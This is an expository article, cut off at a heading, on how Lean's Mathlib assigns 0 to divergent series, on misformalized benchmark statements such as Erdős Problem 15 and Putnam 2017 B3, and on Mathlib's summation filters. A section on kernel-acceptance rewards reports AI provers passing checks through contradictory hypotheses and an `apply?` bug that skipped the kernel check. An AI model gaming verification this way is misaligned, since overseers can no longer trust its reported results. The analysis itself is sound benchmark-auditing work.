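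Leibniz's test for alternating series doesn't apply because n/pₙ doesn't decrease steadily. For example, it rises from 5/11 ≈ 0.455 to 6/13 ≈ 0.462 because 13 follows so soon after 11. Whether n/pₙ rises or falls at a given point depends on the gap to the next prime, so the question is whether large gaps occur more often after even-indexed or odd-indexed primes. Tao makes this precise by proving Said's unpublished observation that Erdős's series converges exactly when the series with terms (−1)^π(m)/(m log m) does, where π(m) is the number of primes up to m.

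Adding each term of Erdős's series to the next gives (−1)ⁿ n(pₙ₊₁ − pₙ)/(pₙpₙ₊₁), plus a remainder whose series converges. The factor pₙ₊₁ − pₙ is the number of integers m with pₙ ≤ m < pₙ₊₁, and π(m) = n for each of them. Since 1/(m log m) is close to n/(pₙpₙ₊₁) for these m, the corresponding terms of the second series add up to nearly the same amount. The differences form an absolutely convergent series.

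Tao then proves convergence assuming a strong quantitative form of the Hardy–Littlewood prime tuples conjecture, which predicts how often the numbers n + h₁, …, n + hₖ are all prime. He needs the prediction to hold up to x with an error of at most a constant times x^(1−ε), for some fixed ε > 0 and for tuples whose length may grow slowly with x. This implies that intervals a little longer than the average gap between primes contain an even number of primes about as often as an odd number. To show this, he replaces the primes with a random model that removes one randomly chosen remainder class for each small prime. Each removal tends to reduce any imbalance between even and odd counts.

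No unconditional proof seems to be known. Tao described the question as open in 2023, and so did the May 2025 preprint *Hölder Continuity of An Alternating Erdős Series on Prime K-TUPLES*.

With `Summable`, none of this matters. For real terms, the translation is:

```
Summable fun k : ℕ ↦
  (-1 : ℝ) ^ (k + 1) * (k + 1) / Nat.nth Nat.Prime k
```

Here `Nat.nth Nat.Prime k` is the k-th prime, counted from 0. The absolute value of each term is n/pₙ, which is at least 1/pₙ, and the series of prime reciprocals diverges. So the series does not converge absolutely and the statement is false. This disproof uses the same fact about prime reciprocals as the one for the Möbius series, and doesn't need the estimate 1/log n.

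Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 15*, a page of the Formal Conjectures collection, used `Summable` for this question as of May 2026. *Formal Conjectures* explains that, in the collection's format for yes-or-no questions at that time, the solver replaces a placeholder with `True` or `False` and proves that this answer is equivalent to the proposition. Here a solver could choose `False` and finish the proof in a few lines, even though the answer to Erdős's question is yes if Tao's assumption about prime tuples is correct. The project inspects every claimed solution of an open problem by hand, so a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing that the proof was too short.

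## Faulty series statements in benchmarks and formalization projects

A competition problem, like Erdős's question, changed meaning when it was translated into Lean. An AI prover used the value 0 that `tsum` assigns to a divergent series to refute a formal statement whose informal original is true.

### Putnam 2017 B3

PutnamBench is a collection of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, written in Lean. Problem B3 of 2017 concerns a power series f(x) = c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² + … whose coefficients are all 0 or 1. Given that f(2/3) = 3/2, one has to prove that f(1/2) is irrational. After fixing the coefficients `c n`, the Lean version ends:

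```
(hf : ∀ x, f x = ∑' n : ℕ, c n * x ^ n) :
  f (2/3) = 3/2 → Irrational (f 1/2)
```

Function application binds more tightly than division in Lean, so `f 1/2` means f(1)/2. The formal theorem is therefore about the series at x = 1, which is the sum of the coefficients.

Infinitely many coefficients are 1. Suppose instead that cₙ = 0 for every n > N. Then 3ᴺ · f(2/3) is the sum of the integers cₙ · 2ⁿ · 3ᴺ⁻ⁿ for n ≤ N, so it is an integer. But 3ᴺ · 3/2 is half of an odd number, so it is not an integer. The series at x = 1 therefore has infinitely many terms equal to 1 and is not summable. So `f 1` is 0, and `f 1/2` is also 0, which is rational.

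This refutes the theorem only if some sequence of coefficients satisfies the hypothesis, because otherwise the implication holds vacuously. A greedy algorithm finds such a sequence. It goes through the powers 1, 2/3, 4/9, … in order and includes each one that fits into what remains of 3/2. The remainder after the decision about (2/3)ⁿ is less than (2/3)ⁿ, so it tends to 0. The resulting sequence has cₙ = 1 at n = 0, 2, 8, 11, 14 and so on, and its true f(1/2) is about 1.254.

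The parity argument also proves the intended theorem. If the coefficients repeated with period m from some point on, summing the geometric series would make f(2/3) a fraction whose denominator is the product of a power of 3 and 3ᵐ − 2ᵐ. That denominator is odd, so the fraction cannot equal 3/2, which has denominator 2 in lowest terms. The coefficients therefore never become periodic. They are the binary digits of f(1/2), so f(1/2) is irrational, because the binary digits of a rational number eventually repeat.

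The formal version fails in this way only because the brackets are missing and Mathlib does not require a proof of summability for infinite sums. With the brackets in place, the conclusion would concern the series at 1/2, where it converges absolutely, and the value 0 at x = 1 would do no harm. If Mathlib did require a proof, Lean would have rejected the formula for f at x = 1, and the author would probably have noticed that something was wrong. *Maestro* proposes adding the brackets and leaving `∑'` unchanged.

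### The other refuted targets

When a worker claims that a theorem is false, Maestro tries in parallel to prove the negation and to build a countermodel, a concrete example that satisfies every hypothesis but violates the conclusion. It accepts the claim only if one of these compiles in Lean against the unchanged original statement. Maestro refuted 22 targets in five benchmarks this way.

| Benchmark | Targets | Refuted | What was wrong |
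|---|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 672 | 2 | missing brackets in 2017 B3; a condition meant to describe a regular pentagon that other point sets also satisfy |
| Lean-IMO-Bench | 60 | 1 | a degenerate position of a point not excluded |
| arXivLean, June 2026 | 48 | 2 | powers of a matrix taken entry by entry; a hypothesis missing in the source paper too |
| FATE-X (algebra) | 100 | 6 | three faulty translations; three faithful translations of false claims |
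| NTP4VC (program verification) | 600 | 11 | nine faulty translations; two programs that are wrong on purpose |

Sixteen of the 22 are translation errors, and the other six were already wrong at the source. Only 2017 B3 depends on the value of a divergent series. One FATE-X problem also uses `tsum`, in a limit as the exponent s decreases to 1. Both of its series converge for s > 1, so `tsum` returns their actual sums. That statement is false because its irreducibility condition over the integers does not exclude constant polynomials.

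In July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024) announced *PutnamBench*, with 640 problems that his team had formalized by hand and cross-checked, but without writing proofs. The team expected errors. Within half an hour of the announcement, David Renshaw pointed to a statement that he suspected did not have its intended meaning. Joseph Myers remarked in the same thread that it is hard to trust a formal statement without formalizing a solution.

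For some time, provers could not supply that test. At the launch, the methods Tsoukalas and his team tried solved one of 640 Lean problems, and in March 2025 the best system on the leaderboard solved 8 of 657. Maestro, using Claude Opus 5, proved 669 of 672 statements and refuted two, leaving one undecided. However, a proof of a formalization that is weaker than the original problem still counts as a success in these results.

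### A lemma that did not need its hypothesis

The zero convention is more benign in a formalization project from February 2026. Tao (2026) launched the project in *New subproject* to formalize part of a preprint by Chirre and Helfgott on estimating sums of non-negative arithmetic functions. One of its lemmas, `S_eq_I`, concerns a sequence a₁, a₂, … and a quantity S(s, x). For s < 1, S(s, x) is the sum of aₙ/nˢ over the positive integers n ≤ x. For s > 1, it is the infinite sum of aₙ/nˢ over n ≥ x.

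The lemma rewrites both cases as one sum over all n, with a weight wₙ that removes the unwanted terms. Put t = (s − 1) · log(n/x). The weight is e⁻ᵗ if t ≥ 0, and 0 if t < 0. In its final form the lemma states

S(s, x) = x^(−s) · Σ aₙ · (x/n) · wₙ.

For positive x, the weight equals (x/n)^(s−1) exactly when n belongs in S(s, x), so each remaining term on the right simplifies to aₙ/nˢ.

The first Lean version carried the comment "may need a summability hypothesis on a". Pietro Monticone gave the lemma to Aristotle, an AI prover from the company Harmonic, which refuted it for a different reason. Its counterexample has aₙ = 1 for all n, s = 0 and x = 2, so S(0, 2) should be 1 + 1 = 2. But the sum on the right ran over the natural numbers from n = 0 and comes to 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. The first 2 is the term at n = 0, which is non-zero because Mathlib sets 0⁰ = 1 and log 0 = 0. Helfgott guessed the cause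 from the chat, and Tao confirmed that he had repeatedly written sums over the positive integers as sums over the natural numbers.

The next version summed over positive integers, and Aristotle refuted that too, with aₙ = 1, s = 0 and x = −1. No positive integer is at most −1, so the left side is an empty sum, which equals 0. On the right, Mathlib's logarithm satisfies log(−n) = log n, so the weight is 1 at n = 1 and 0 at every later n, and the sum is −1. The preprint doesn't need to rule out negative x, because nobody would use the formula there.

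Aristotle then proved a corrected lemma. Monticone described the correction as the added hypothesis x > 0, but the new statement also replaces the factor x/nˢ with x/n. This second change was also necessary, because for aₙ = 1, s = 2 and x = 1, the old formula equates the sum of 1/n², about 1.645, with the sum of 1/n³, about 1.202.

This false equation caused confusion before Monticone posted the correction. Lean lets a proof cite a lemma whose own proof is still a `sorry`, so Aristotle could use `S_eq_I` with these values to derive a contradiction, from which it proved another lemma of the project. Tao had to trace the long proof through several absurd statements to find the source of the contradiction.

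The proved version has no summability hypothesis. For s < 1 it doesn't need one, because only finitely many terms on either side are non-zero. For s > 1, the terms on the right are those on the left multiplied by xˢ, which the factor x^(−s) in front cancels. Aristotle's proof takes the factor out with `tsum_mul_left`, which holds for every series. It also passes from the natural numbers to the positive integers, which only drops a zero term. If the series is not summable, both sides are 0.

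When aₙ = n, s = 2 and x = 1, the left side is the harmonic series, and the lemma reduces to 0 = 0. When aₙ = (−1)ⁿ⁺¹ n instead, the left side is the alternating harmonic series. The textbook equation is then log 2 = log 2, which is also true, but the Lean lemma again gives only 0 = 0.

The lemma is still correct and useful. The preprint is mainly about the Chebyshev sum, whose function Λ satisfies Λ(n) ≤ log n, so the sum of Λ(n)/nˢ converges for every s > 1 and the lemma has its textbook meaning in that case. Anyone who uses it to bound S(s, x) for another sequence must prove summability separately. A later proposition in the same file, `prop_2_4_minus`, evidently includes a summability hypothesis, since Aristotle supplies a proof of summability when it applies the proposition to the zero sequence.

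Other errors in the project did not involve infinite sums. Tao had pasted formulas from a PDF, which flattened subscripts and led to errors in the AI tool's translation. In two corollaries about finite sums of Λ(n)/n, the expression log x − γ ended up in an exponent of n. Aristotle refuted one at x = e¹⁰⁰, where the term for n = 2 alone exceeds 10²⁹.

### An audit of five benchmarks

These cases came to light because someone ran a strong prover on particular statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports a more systematic search of 13 released variants of miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMATH, CombiBench and ProverBench, which contain about 10,000 problems, including many duplicates.

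Their main tool is a set of twelve checkers written in Lean. Most look for an operation that can return a junk value and try to prove the condition that rules that value out. For a division a/b, for example, the checker tries to prove b ≠ 0 from the hypotheses and reports a finding if it cannot. Other checkers look for contradictory hypotheses, small counterexamples, unused variables and added axioms.

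The checkers produced 4,833 findings, of which 1,518 concern division by zero and 796 concern subtraction of natural numbers, where Lean sets 2 − 3 = 0. A finding is a warning and may be harmless. The authors labelled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand and judged 42 of them real. Of all the findings, 398 have a mechanical certificate of an error, such as a counterexample. Half of these, 199, are axioms declared in ProverBench's files, and a prover could simply cite them.

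No checker tests whether the function inside a `∑'` is summable. The counterexample search is unlikely to catch errors from non-summable series, because it relies on statements that Lean can decide by computation and on small finite ranges of values. So the 4,833 findings do not measure how often statements about infinite sums are faulty, and the absence of such errors from the list is not evidence that they are rare.

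Ammanamanchi and colleagues also asked language models to compare informal and formal statements. On 92 problems with known labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning detected 87% of the errors, but about seven in ten of the errors it flagged were false alarms. One example in the prompts resembles a faulty series statement. An exercise asks for an antiderivative of −1/(3 sin⁶(x/3)), but the Lean version uses `∫ x, …`, which is the integral over the whole real line. The researchers classify this as a wrong definition. The function is not integrable near 0, so Mathlib's integral defaults to 0, as `tsum` does for a series that is not summable.

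### Where series errors fit in a taxonomy

*Formal Conjectures* classifies its 291 corrected misformalizations by where the error arose. For translation errors, the informal statement is accurate and explicit. For underspecification errors, it is accurate but omits something. For source errors, the informal text is not what its author intended.

| Level | Type of error | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
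| Translation | syntactic: Lean parses the formula differently | 9 | `f 1/2` in Putnam 2017 B3 |
| Translation | semantic: Lean represents a type or operation differently | 103 | the sum from n = 0 in `S_eq_I` |
| Translation | misrepresentation: the formula has a different content | 140 | log x − γ in an exponent |
| Underspecified | implicit convention | 23 | x > 0 in `S_eq_I` |
| Source | reporting: the problem changed as people repeated it | 15 | Erdős Problem 918, where "at most ℵ₀" became "ℵ₀" |
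| Source | mathematical: the source is mistaken | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

The first four examples come from the other projects and are not among the 291. A misreading of `∑'` or `Summable` belongs with the semantic errors, but the paper does not divide those 103 further, so we can't tell how many involve series. Putnam 2017 B3 shows that one statement can need two labels, because its author made a syntactic error and the semantic convention determined what the resulting formula meant.

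Syntactic errors are rare in this count, perhaps because Lean rejects most misplaced brackets as type errors. But Lean accepted one version of Erdős Problem 1054 in which a misplaced bracket produced the upper limit of a sequence of propositions instead of a sequence of numbers.

### What kernel acceptance rewards

When the reward is kernel acceptance, even a good prover gets no reward for attempting a false statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues demonstrated this on 20 statements with certified faults. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B and Kimina-Prover-8B inevitably solved none of the originals, but they solved three and two, respectively, after the researchers corrected the statements. Both the counts and the models are small.

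For strong provers, false statements can account for the whole gap to a perfect score. On NTP4VC, Claude Opus 5 in an ordinary coding agent proved 589 of 600 targets. Maestro refuted the remaining 11, so the agent had proved every provable target. On FATE-X, the highest possible score is at most 94 out of 100, so Maestro's 91 with Claude Fable 5 is at most three points below it.

In training, a false statement mostly wastes computation. Methods that compare several attempts at the same problem and reinforce the successful ones get no training signal from a problem on which every attempt must fail. A system that also rewards disproofs does reward a disproof of the false version of Putnam 2017 B3, but the argument is unrelated to the irrationality of f(1/2). For the `Summable` version of Erdős Problem 15, it would reward a few lines about prime reciprocals. These are inferences from how such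 rewards work, and no experiment in these papers measures how a faulty series affects training.

A trivially true statement has the opposite effect. A prover would earn the same reward for the short proof of the `∑'` version of the Möbius equation as for a formal proof of the textbook equation. If a training set contained many such statements, a prover would plausibly learn to try `tsum_eq_zero_of_not_summable` whenever the right side is 0.

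Nobody appears to have documented a prover exploiting a faulty series statement, but provers have exploited other vacuous statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues print a model's proof of a CombiBench problem about a periodic word with minimal period N. The Lean statement assumed that the word had no period smaller than N, not even 0. In Mathlib, every word has period 0, so the hypotheses were contradictory, and the model proved the conclusion from the contradiction without any combinatorics. In at least three other cases, proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 passed because a bug in older versions of Lean let the tactic `apply?` skip the kernel check.

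The paper concludes from the `apply?` cases that provers trained by reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The printed proofs show that models produce solutions that exploit loopholes, but not that training taught them to look for loopholes. Showing that would require comparing a model's behaviour before and after training on faulty statements, and the paper reports no such comparison for `tsum` or any other fault.

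Trivial successes are also harder to find than impossible problems, because nobody has a reason to re-examine a solved problem. The audit of 100 statements in *Formal Conjectures* is useful here because people and language models examined statements whether or not a prover had solved them. It found three weakened statements, at most two of which had a trivial shortcut, and four unprovable ones, which limit any prover to solving 96 of the 100. Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof reported no disproofs in any of its runs on this set, so an automatic search can miss even false statements.

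Experts may disagree about what a prover achieved by solving a misstated problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues, for example, describe Aristotle's proof of Erdős Problem 124 as a trivial proof that exploited a weaker formulation than Erdős intended. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the Lean statement had contained an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof did not use it.

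## Summation filters: conditional convergence in Mathlib

Erdős asked whether the partial sums of the series with terms (−1)ⁿ n/pₙ converge in the given order. For a long time, Mathlib had no short way to state this question. Users wrote out the limit of the partial sums by hand, as in Mathlib's version of Leibniz's formula for π/4. They can now give `HasSum`, `Summable` and `∑'` a summation filter that determines which finite sums must approach the limit.

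The change goes back to a theorem about Dirichlet series in Roblot (2024), *Summable if partial sums tend to zero*. The theorem is that if a₁, a₂, … are complex numbers whose partial sums a₁ + … + aₙ grow no faster than a constant times nʳ, then the series with terms aₙ/nˢ converges for every s with real part greater than r. When the aₙ are 1, −1, 1, −1, …, the series is η(s). The partial sums of the aₙ are bounded, so r can be 0, and η(s) converges for every s with positive real part. But it converges only conditionally when the real part is at most 1, so the theorem becomes false if one replaces "converges" with `Summable`.

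Roblot needed the result for the analytic class number formula, where the aₙ are natural numbers and the problem does not arise. David Loeffler had asked for more general results when reviewing an earlier contribution of Roblot's, and he apologised for the extra work. Michael Stoll added that an L-series that converges at one point is complex differentiable everywhere to the right of it, and that Mathlib lacked this theorem because convergence in the library meant absolute convergence. Mitchell Lee called the missing notion "a gap in the library".

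### The discussion of December 2024

The next day, Lee proposed a separate conditional sum for any index type with an order in which closed intervals are finite. `HasConditionalSum f a` would mean that the sum of f over the indices from l to u tends to a as l moves towards the bottom of the order and u moves independently towards the top. On the natural numbers, l is eventually 0, so this is the textbook definition.

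Everyone in the discussion accepted the definition for ℕ but disagreed about the integers. Yury Kudryashov asked why the two ends of the range should move independently, when one could also sum from −N to N, similar to the Cauchy principal value of an integral. The series of 1/n over the integers has a sum only in the symmetric sense, because its terms cancel from −N to N but not from −N to 2N.

Lee preferred independent ends. In a complete group they require the positive and the negative half of the series to converge separately, which is how most texts on complex analysis read a two-sided power series. The same definition also works for pairs of natural numbers, where the intervals are rectangles, as in Apostol's *Mathematical Analysis*. And symmetric sums have a defect, since shifting every term by one place can change the value. For example, let f(n) be 1 for n ≥ 0 and −1 for n < 0. From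 −N to N there are N + 1 positive terms and N negative ones, so the symmetric sum is 1. For the shifted function f(n + 1) there are N + 2 and N − 1, and the sum is 3. (The shift adds f(N + 1) and removes f(−N), so it does no harm if the terms tend to 0.)

Loeffler replied that symmetric sums are the ones people use, both in Fourier theory and for E₂. He doubted there is a single right definition on any index type other than ℕ, and was wary of the nLab, the wiki Lee had cited, because analysis is not its focus. Still, he encouraged Lee to go ahead, since all the proposals agreed on ℕ.

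Lee would have preferred to extend `tsum` to conditionally convergent series instead of adding a second function. But some theorems rely on the junk value, and a conditional sum needs an order on the index type, while `tsum` also has to work for types without one. So he settled on a separate function, `ctsum`, with the notation `∑ᶜ`.

Less than six hours after Lee's first message, Mario Carneiro suggested changing one symbol in the existing definition instead. His version replaces `atTop`, the filter along which the definition takes the limit, with a parameter `L`, which can be any filter on the finite sets of indices. Choosing `atTop` gives the unconditional sum, and choosing the filter of initial segments {0, …, n − 1} gives the textbook sum on ℕ. Independent ends, symmetric intervals and rectangles are also choices of `L`, so nobody had to decide which of them was right. Loeffler replied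 "Chapeau", and Lee was convinced too.

Johan Commelin wondered whether L could be the last argument, with a default value, while Carneiro preferred a separate definition. For the notation, Roblot suggested `∑ᶠ`, which already stands for `finsum`, and Kudryashov suggested `∑'[f] i, a i`. Jireh Loreaux worried that a long filter name would make Kudryashov's notation hard to read. Mathlib adopted Commelin's default value and Kudryashov's brackets.

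Lee said at the end that he was busy and would be happy for someone else to write the code. The following August, Hu (2025) asked in *conditional convergent series in lean* how to define the sum of (−1)ⁿ/n, and the only reply was a link to the December discussion. On 15 December 2025, Mathlib deprecated some older names in a file that uses the filters, so the filters were in the library by then.

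### The structure and the alternating harmonic series

A `SummationFilter β` is a filter on the finite subsets of β, wrapped in a structure of its own. The header of `HasSum` now reads as follows, again without the type assumptions:

```
def HasSum (f : β → α) (a : α)
    (L : SummationFilter β := SummationFilter.unconditional β) : Prop
```

The `:=` gives L a default value, so `HasSum f a`, `Summable f` and `∑' n, f n` mean the same as before. `∑'[L] n, f n` is the sum of f along L if there is one and 0 otherwise.

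The filter `conditional β` is Lee's proposal in the new form. Mathlib proves that on ℕ it amounts to taking the sums over `Finset.range n`, which is {0, …, n − 1}, as n goes to infinity. For the alternating harmonic series, the sum over `Finset.range (2 * n)` has n positive terms, which add up to H₂ₙ − ½Hₙ, and n negative ones, which add up to −½Hₙ, where Hₘ is again 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. The whole sum is H₂ₙ − Hₙ, and since Hₘ is close to log m + γ, it tends to log 2. The sum over `Finset.range (2 * n + 1)` has one more term, 1/(2n + 1), which tends to 0. So all the partial sums tend to log 2, which gives:

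```
HasSum (fun n : ℕ ↦ (-1 : ℝ)^n / (n + 1)) (Real.log 2)
  (SummationFilter.conditional ℕ)
```

The theorem `HasSum.tsum_eq` turns this into an equation, so `∑'[SummationFilter.conditional ℕ] n : ℕ, (-1 : ℝ)^n / (n + 1)` equals log 2. Without the bracketed filter, the expression is still 0.

The name `conditional` can mislead, because textbooks call a series conditionally convergent only if it does not converge absolutely, whereas `Summable f (conditional ℕ)` means only that the series converges. The theorem `HasSum.tendsto_sum_nat`, from Mathlib's *Infinite sums and products over ℕ and ℤ*, shows that every unconditional sum is also a sum along `conditional ℕ`, so 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … still has sum 2. For a real series, "conditionally convergent" is `Summable f (conditional ℕ) ∧ ¬Summable f`.

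### The value zero along a filter

A summation filter can give more series a sum, but the definition of `∑'[L]` has the same last branch as that of `∑'`, which returns 0 when the series has no sum. The harmonic series and 1 − 1 + 1 − … have no sum even along `conditional ℕ`, so `∑'[conditional ℕ]` returns 0 for both. As with `∑'`, if `∑'[L] n, f n` equals some c ≠ 0, then `HasSum f c L` holds.

With `∑'[conditional ℕ]`, the Möbius function equation Σ μ(n) log n / n = −1 becomes true. Because −1 is not the default value 0, a proof of the equation shows that the series converges, so it has the full strength of the prime number theorem. The equation Σ μ(n)/n = 0 is also true, but it still has an easy proof that does not determine whether the series converges. If the partial sums converge, their limit is 0 by the argument from 1/ζ(s), and if they do not, the value is 0 by default. Von Mangoldt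 proved that the series does converge to 0, which has to be stated using `HasSum` with the value 0 and the filter `conditional ℕ`.

Mathlib's *Infinite sums and products in topological groups* states the rule for negation for an arbitrary filter L, but the rule for reordering does not hold for every filter. If σ is a permutation of ℕ, the function f ∘ σ can have a different sum from f along `conditional ℕ`, as the rearrangement with half the sum shows. Mathlib replaces the old rule with `Function.Injective.hasSum_map_iff`, by which f ∘ σ has sum a along L exactly when f has sum a along the image of L under σ. For `conditional ℕ`, that image consists of the sets {σ(0), …, σ(n − 1)}, so the rearranged series is the original one with its finite sums taken in another order.

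### `NeBot` and `LeAtTop`

A summation filter can be any filter on finite sets, including ones that don't describe addition in any useful way, so many theorems assume one of two conditions.

`L.LeAtTop` means that any given finite set of indices is eventually contained in the sets along L. This guarantees that every unconditionally summable function has the same sum along L as it does unconditionally. The filter of the sets {5, 6, …, n} violates the condition, and along it the series with terms 1/2ⁿ has the sum 1/16 instead of 2. Lee mentioned such filters as a way to write sums that start at 5. But along the filter of the one-element sets {N} as N goes to infinity, the "sum" of a function is the limit of its terms, so 1 + 1 + 1 + … has the sum 1.

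The uniqueness of sums requires `L.NeBot`, which excludes the degenerate filter ⊥, along which every statement eventually holds. For example, suppose β has two elements, neither below the other. All its intervals are finite, so the filter `conditional β` exists, but no element lies above both, so the filter is ⊥. If f has the values 1 and 2, then `HasSum f 3 (conditional β)` and `HasSum f 5 (conditional β)` are both true.

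`∑'[L]` still needs a value in this case. By the theorem `tsum_bot` it equals `finsum`, which gives 3 in the example and 0 for functions with infinite support. (The comment beside the theorem says 1 for infinite support. That is the default for products, and presumably somebody copied the comment from there.)

Neither condition implies the other, since ⊥ satisfies only `LeAtTop` and the filter of the sets {5, …, n} satisfies only `NeBot`. On a finite index type, only the default filter satisfies both. This is desirable because the order of a finite sum should not matter.

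### Series indexed by the integers

Mathlib has both definitions that Lee and Loeffler argued about. `conditional ℤ` lets the two ends of the summation interval move independently. Mathlib's *Sums over symmetric integer intervals* adds `symmetricIcc`, for the intervals from −N to N, `symmetricIco`, which leaves out N, and `symmetricIoc`, which leaves out −N. A fourth filter leaves out both ends, but on ℤ it is the same as `symmetricIcc`.

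Three functions are enough to tell these filters apart. One comes from Lee's example of a formula that reconstructs a signal from its values at the integers. If the signal is constantly 1, the formula for the point 1/2 is the series with terms (−1)ⁿ/(π(1/2 − n)). In order of increasing |n|, the terms with n ≤ 0 and those with n ≥ 1 each form 2/π times Leibniz's series 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − …, so each half sums to 1/2. The other two functions are 1/n and the function f from Lee's objection, with the values 1 and −1.

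| Term at n | default | `conditional ℤ` | `symmetricIcc ℤ` | `symmetricIco ℤ` | `symmetricIoc ℤ` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1)ⁿ/(π(1/2 − n)) | no sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/n, with 1/0 = 0 | no sum | no sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if n ≥ 0, otherwise −1 | no sum | no sum | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Wherever the table has "no sum", the corresponding `∑'` returns 0. All five expressions in the second row therefore equal 0, but only the last three have 0 as an actual limit. The third row also shows that a function can be summable along a symmetric filter without its terms tending to 0.

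A series with a sum along `conditional ℤ` has the same sum along the symmetric filters, because their intervals are among those used by `conditional ℤ`. This is an instance of the theorem `Summable.mono_filter`, which says that a series summable along one filter is also summable along any finer one.

### Pairs of integers and E₂

Finite sets of pairs can grow in many more ways, but along `conditional (ℕ × ℕ)` the sets are rectangles. In the array with 1 on the diagonal and −1 just below it, every rectangle at least as wide as it is tall sums to 1, and every rectangle that is taller than it is wide sums to 0. So the array has no sum along this filter either.

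The Eisenstein series of weight 2 is the classical case. For an even number k ≥ 4 and a complex number z with positive imaginary part, the Eisenstein series of weight k adds 1/(mz + n)ᵏ over all pairs of integers (m, n) except (0, 0), and it converges absolutely. Replacing z by −1/z turns mz + n into (nz − m)/z, which permutes the pairs and multiplies the sum by zᵏ. This symmetry makes the series a modular form. For k = 2, the absolute values have an infinite sum. About R² pairs have |mz + n| between R and 2R, and each contributes about 1/R², so every doubling of R adds roughly the same amount.

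So we have to fix an order. *Introduction to Modular Forms*, a set of university exercises, sums over n first and then over m, and warns against exchanging the two. The sum in this order is usually called G₂(z).

At z = i, the sum of the terms 1/(mi + n)² depends on the order of summation. The row m = 0 contributes twice the sum of 1/n², which is π²/3 or about 3.290. The rows m = 1 and m = −1 each contribute about −0.074, the other rows contribute almost nothing, and the total is π. Multiplying mi + n by i gives ni − m, which exchanges rows and columns, up to a sign of the index, and changes the sign of every term. Adding by columns therefore gives −π. The sum over each square |m| ≤ N, |n| ≤ N is 0, because the multiplication maps the square to itself but changes the sign of its sum. The plain `∑'` over pairs is also 0, but only because `tsum` returns 0 by default when a series is not summable.

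For general z, we can isolate the part that depends on the order. Apart from a few terms with a zero denominator,

1/(mz + n)² = 1/((mz + n)²(mz + n + 1)) + (1/(mz + n) − 1/(mz + n + 1)).

The first part on the right shrinks like 1/R³ and converges absolutely, so the order of summation does not affect it. The second part telescopes. Summing it over n from −N to N − 1 leaves 1/(mz − N) − 1/(mz + N), which tends to 0 as N grows. Summing over n first therefore makes the second part 0 for each m, and 0 in total.

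If we sum over m first, we have to add 1/(mz − N) − 1/(mz + N) over all m before N goes to infinity. At z = i this difference is −2N/(m² + N²). Each one tends to 0, but there are more and more values of m at which it is not yet small. Their sum over m approximates the area under −2/(1 + x²), with x = m/N, and that area is −2π. Mathlib's *Summability of E2* proves the general result with the series for the cotangent:

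```
∑' m : ℤ, ∑'[SummationFilter.symmetricIco ℤ] n : ℤ,
  (1 / (m * z + n) - 1 / (m * z + n + 1)) = 0

∑'[SummationFilter.symmetricIco ℤ] n : ℤ, ∑' m : ℤ,
  (1 / (m * z + n) - 1 / (m * z + n + 1)) = -2 * Real.pi * Complex.I / z
```

The first equation would also be true if the inner series had no sums, so it matters that the same file proves they are summable in a separate lemma. The half-open intervals are convenient because they make the telescoping exact.

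In the 2024 discussion, Chris Birkbeck was experimenting with defining G₂ as an explicit limit of sums over m from −N to N, with a plain `∑'` over n inside. Mathlib's definition keeps this order of summation and uses a symmetric summation filter for the outer sum. E₂ is G₂ divided by 2ζ(2), or π²/3, so that E₂(z) tends to 1 as the imaginary part of z grows. A plain `∑'` over m would give the same value, since the rows shrink exponentially, but the filter is useful in proofs that work with the finite sums from −N to N.

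Replacing z by −1/z exchanges the roles of m and n, so the difference between the two orders turns up in the transformation law:

z⁻² G₂(−1/z) = G₂(z) − 2πi/z

At z = i the left side is −G₂(i), and the formula gives G₂(i) = π, as before. Because of the extra term, G₂ and E₂ are not modular forms. *Slash action on E2*, the documentation page for Mathlib's proof of this law, has the opposite sign in front of 2πi/z in its overview, which would make G₂(i) = −π. The overview of *Summability of E2* also mixes up the order of the two sums. The theorems lead to the law as given here, which agrees with the formula in Fungrim, an online collection of formulas for special functions.

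## What other proof assistants do with divergent series

Mathlib's plain `∑'` gives the alternating harmonic series the value 0, and getting log 2 requires a summation filter. Isabelle's basic notation for series adds the terms in order, so it gives log 2. A second Isabelle function, added later, takes the limit of sums over finite sets and returns 0 when that limit does not exist.

### An unspecified value in Isabelle

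Fleuriot (1998), in *Series.thy*, defines the sum of a series in two steps:

```
f sums s  ⟷  (λn. ∑i<n. f i) ⇢ s
suminf f  =  (THE s. f sums s)
```

The first line is the textbook definition. In the second line, `THE s. P s` means "the s with property P". Isabelle's logic has an axiom that fixes its value when exactly one s has the property. Otherwise, the expression still denotes some element of the type, because functions in Isabelle are total too, but no axiom determines which one.

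In Isabelle, the `suminf` of the alternating harmonic series is log 2, the series' only limit. The harmonic series has no real limit, so its `suminf` is an unspecified real number. Isabelle's axioms hold whichever number `THE` returns, so Isabelle can prove neither that this number is 0 nor that it isn't.

However, the number is the same for every divergent real series. If f and g both diverge, then `f sums s` and `g sums s` are false for every s. They are therefore the same property of s, and `THE` returns the same result for both. So it can be proved in Isabelle that 1 + 1 + 1 + … and 1 − 1 + 1 − … have the same `suminf`, just as it can in Lean for `∑'`. As in Lean, the statement that some number equals `suminf f` is true for every f, so it doesn't show that the series converges.

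Since u could be any real number, few laws hold without a hypothesis. If f diverges, so does −f, and the negation rule becomes u = −u, which would force u to be 0. The rule for scaling by 2 becomes u = 2u, and the rule that non-negative terms have a non-negative sum becomes u ≥ 0. Isabelle can prove none of these, so the file assumes `summable f` in `suminf_minus`, `suminf_mult` and `suminf_nonneg`. Mathlib's versions for real series need no such assumption. Addition and splitting off the first term require summability in both systems.

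The direct way to state a result in Isabelle is `f sums c`. By the lemma `sums_iff`, this means that f is summable and `suminf f` equals c.

### A second sum in Isabelle, with 0 as the default

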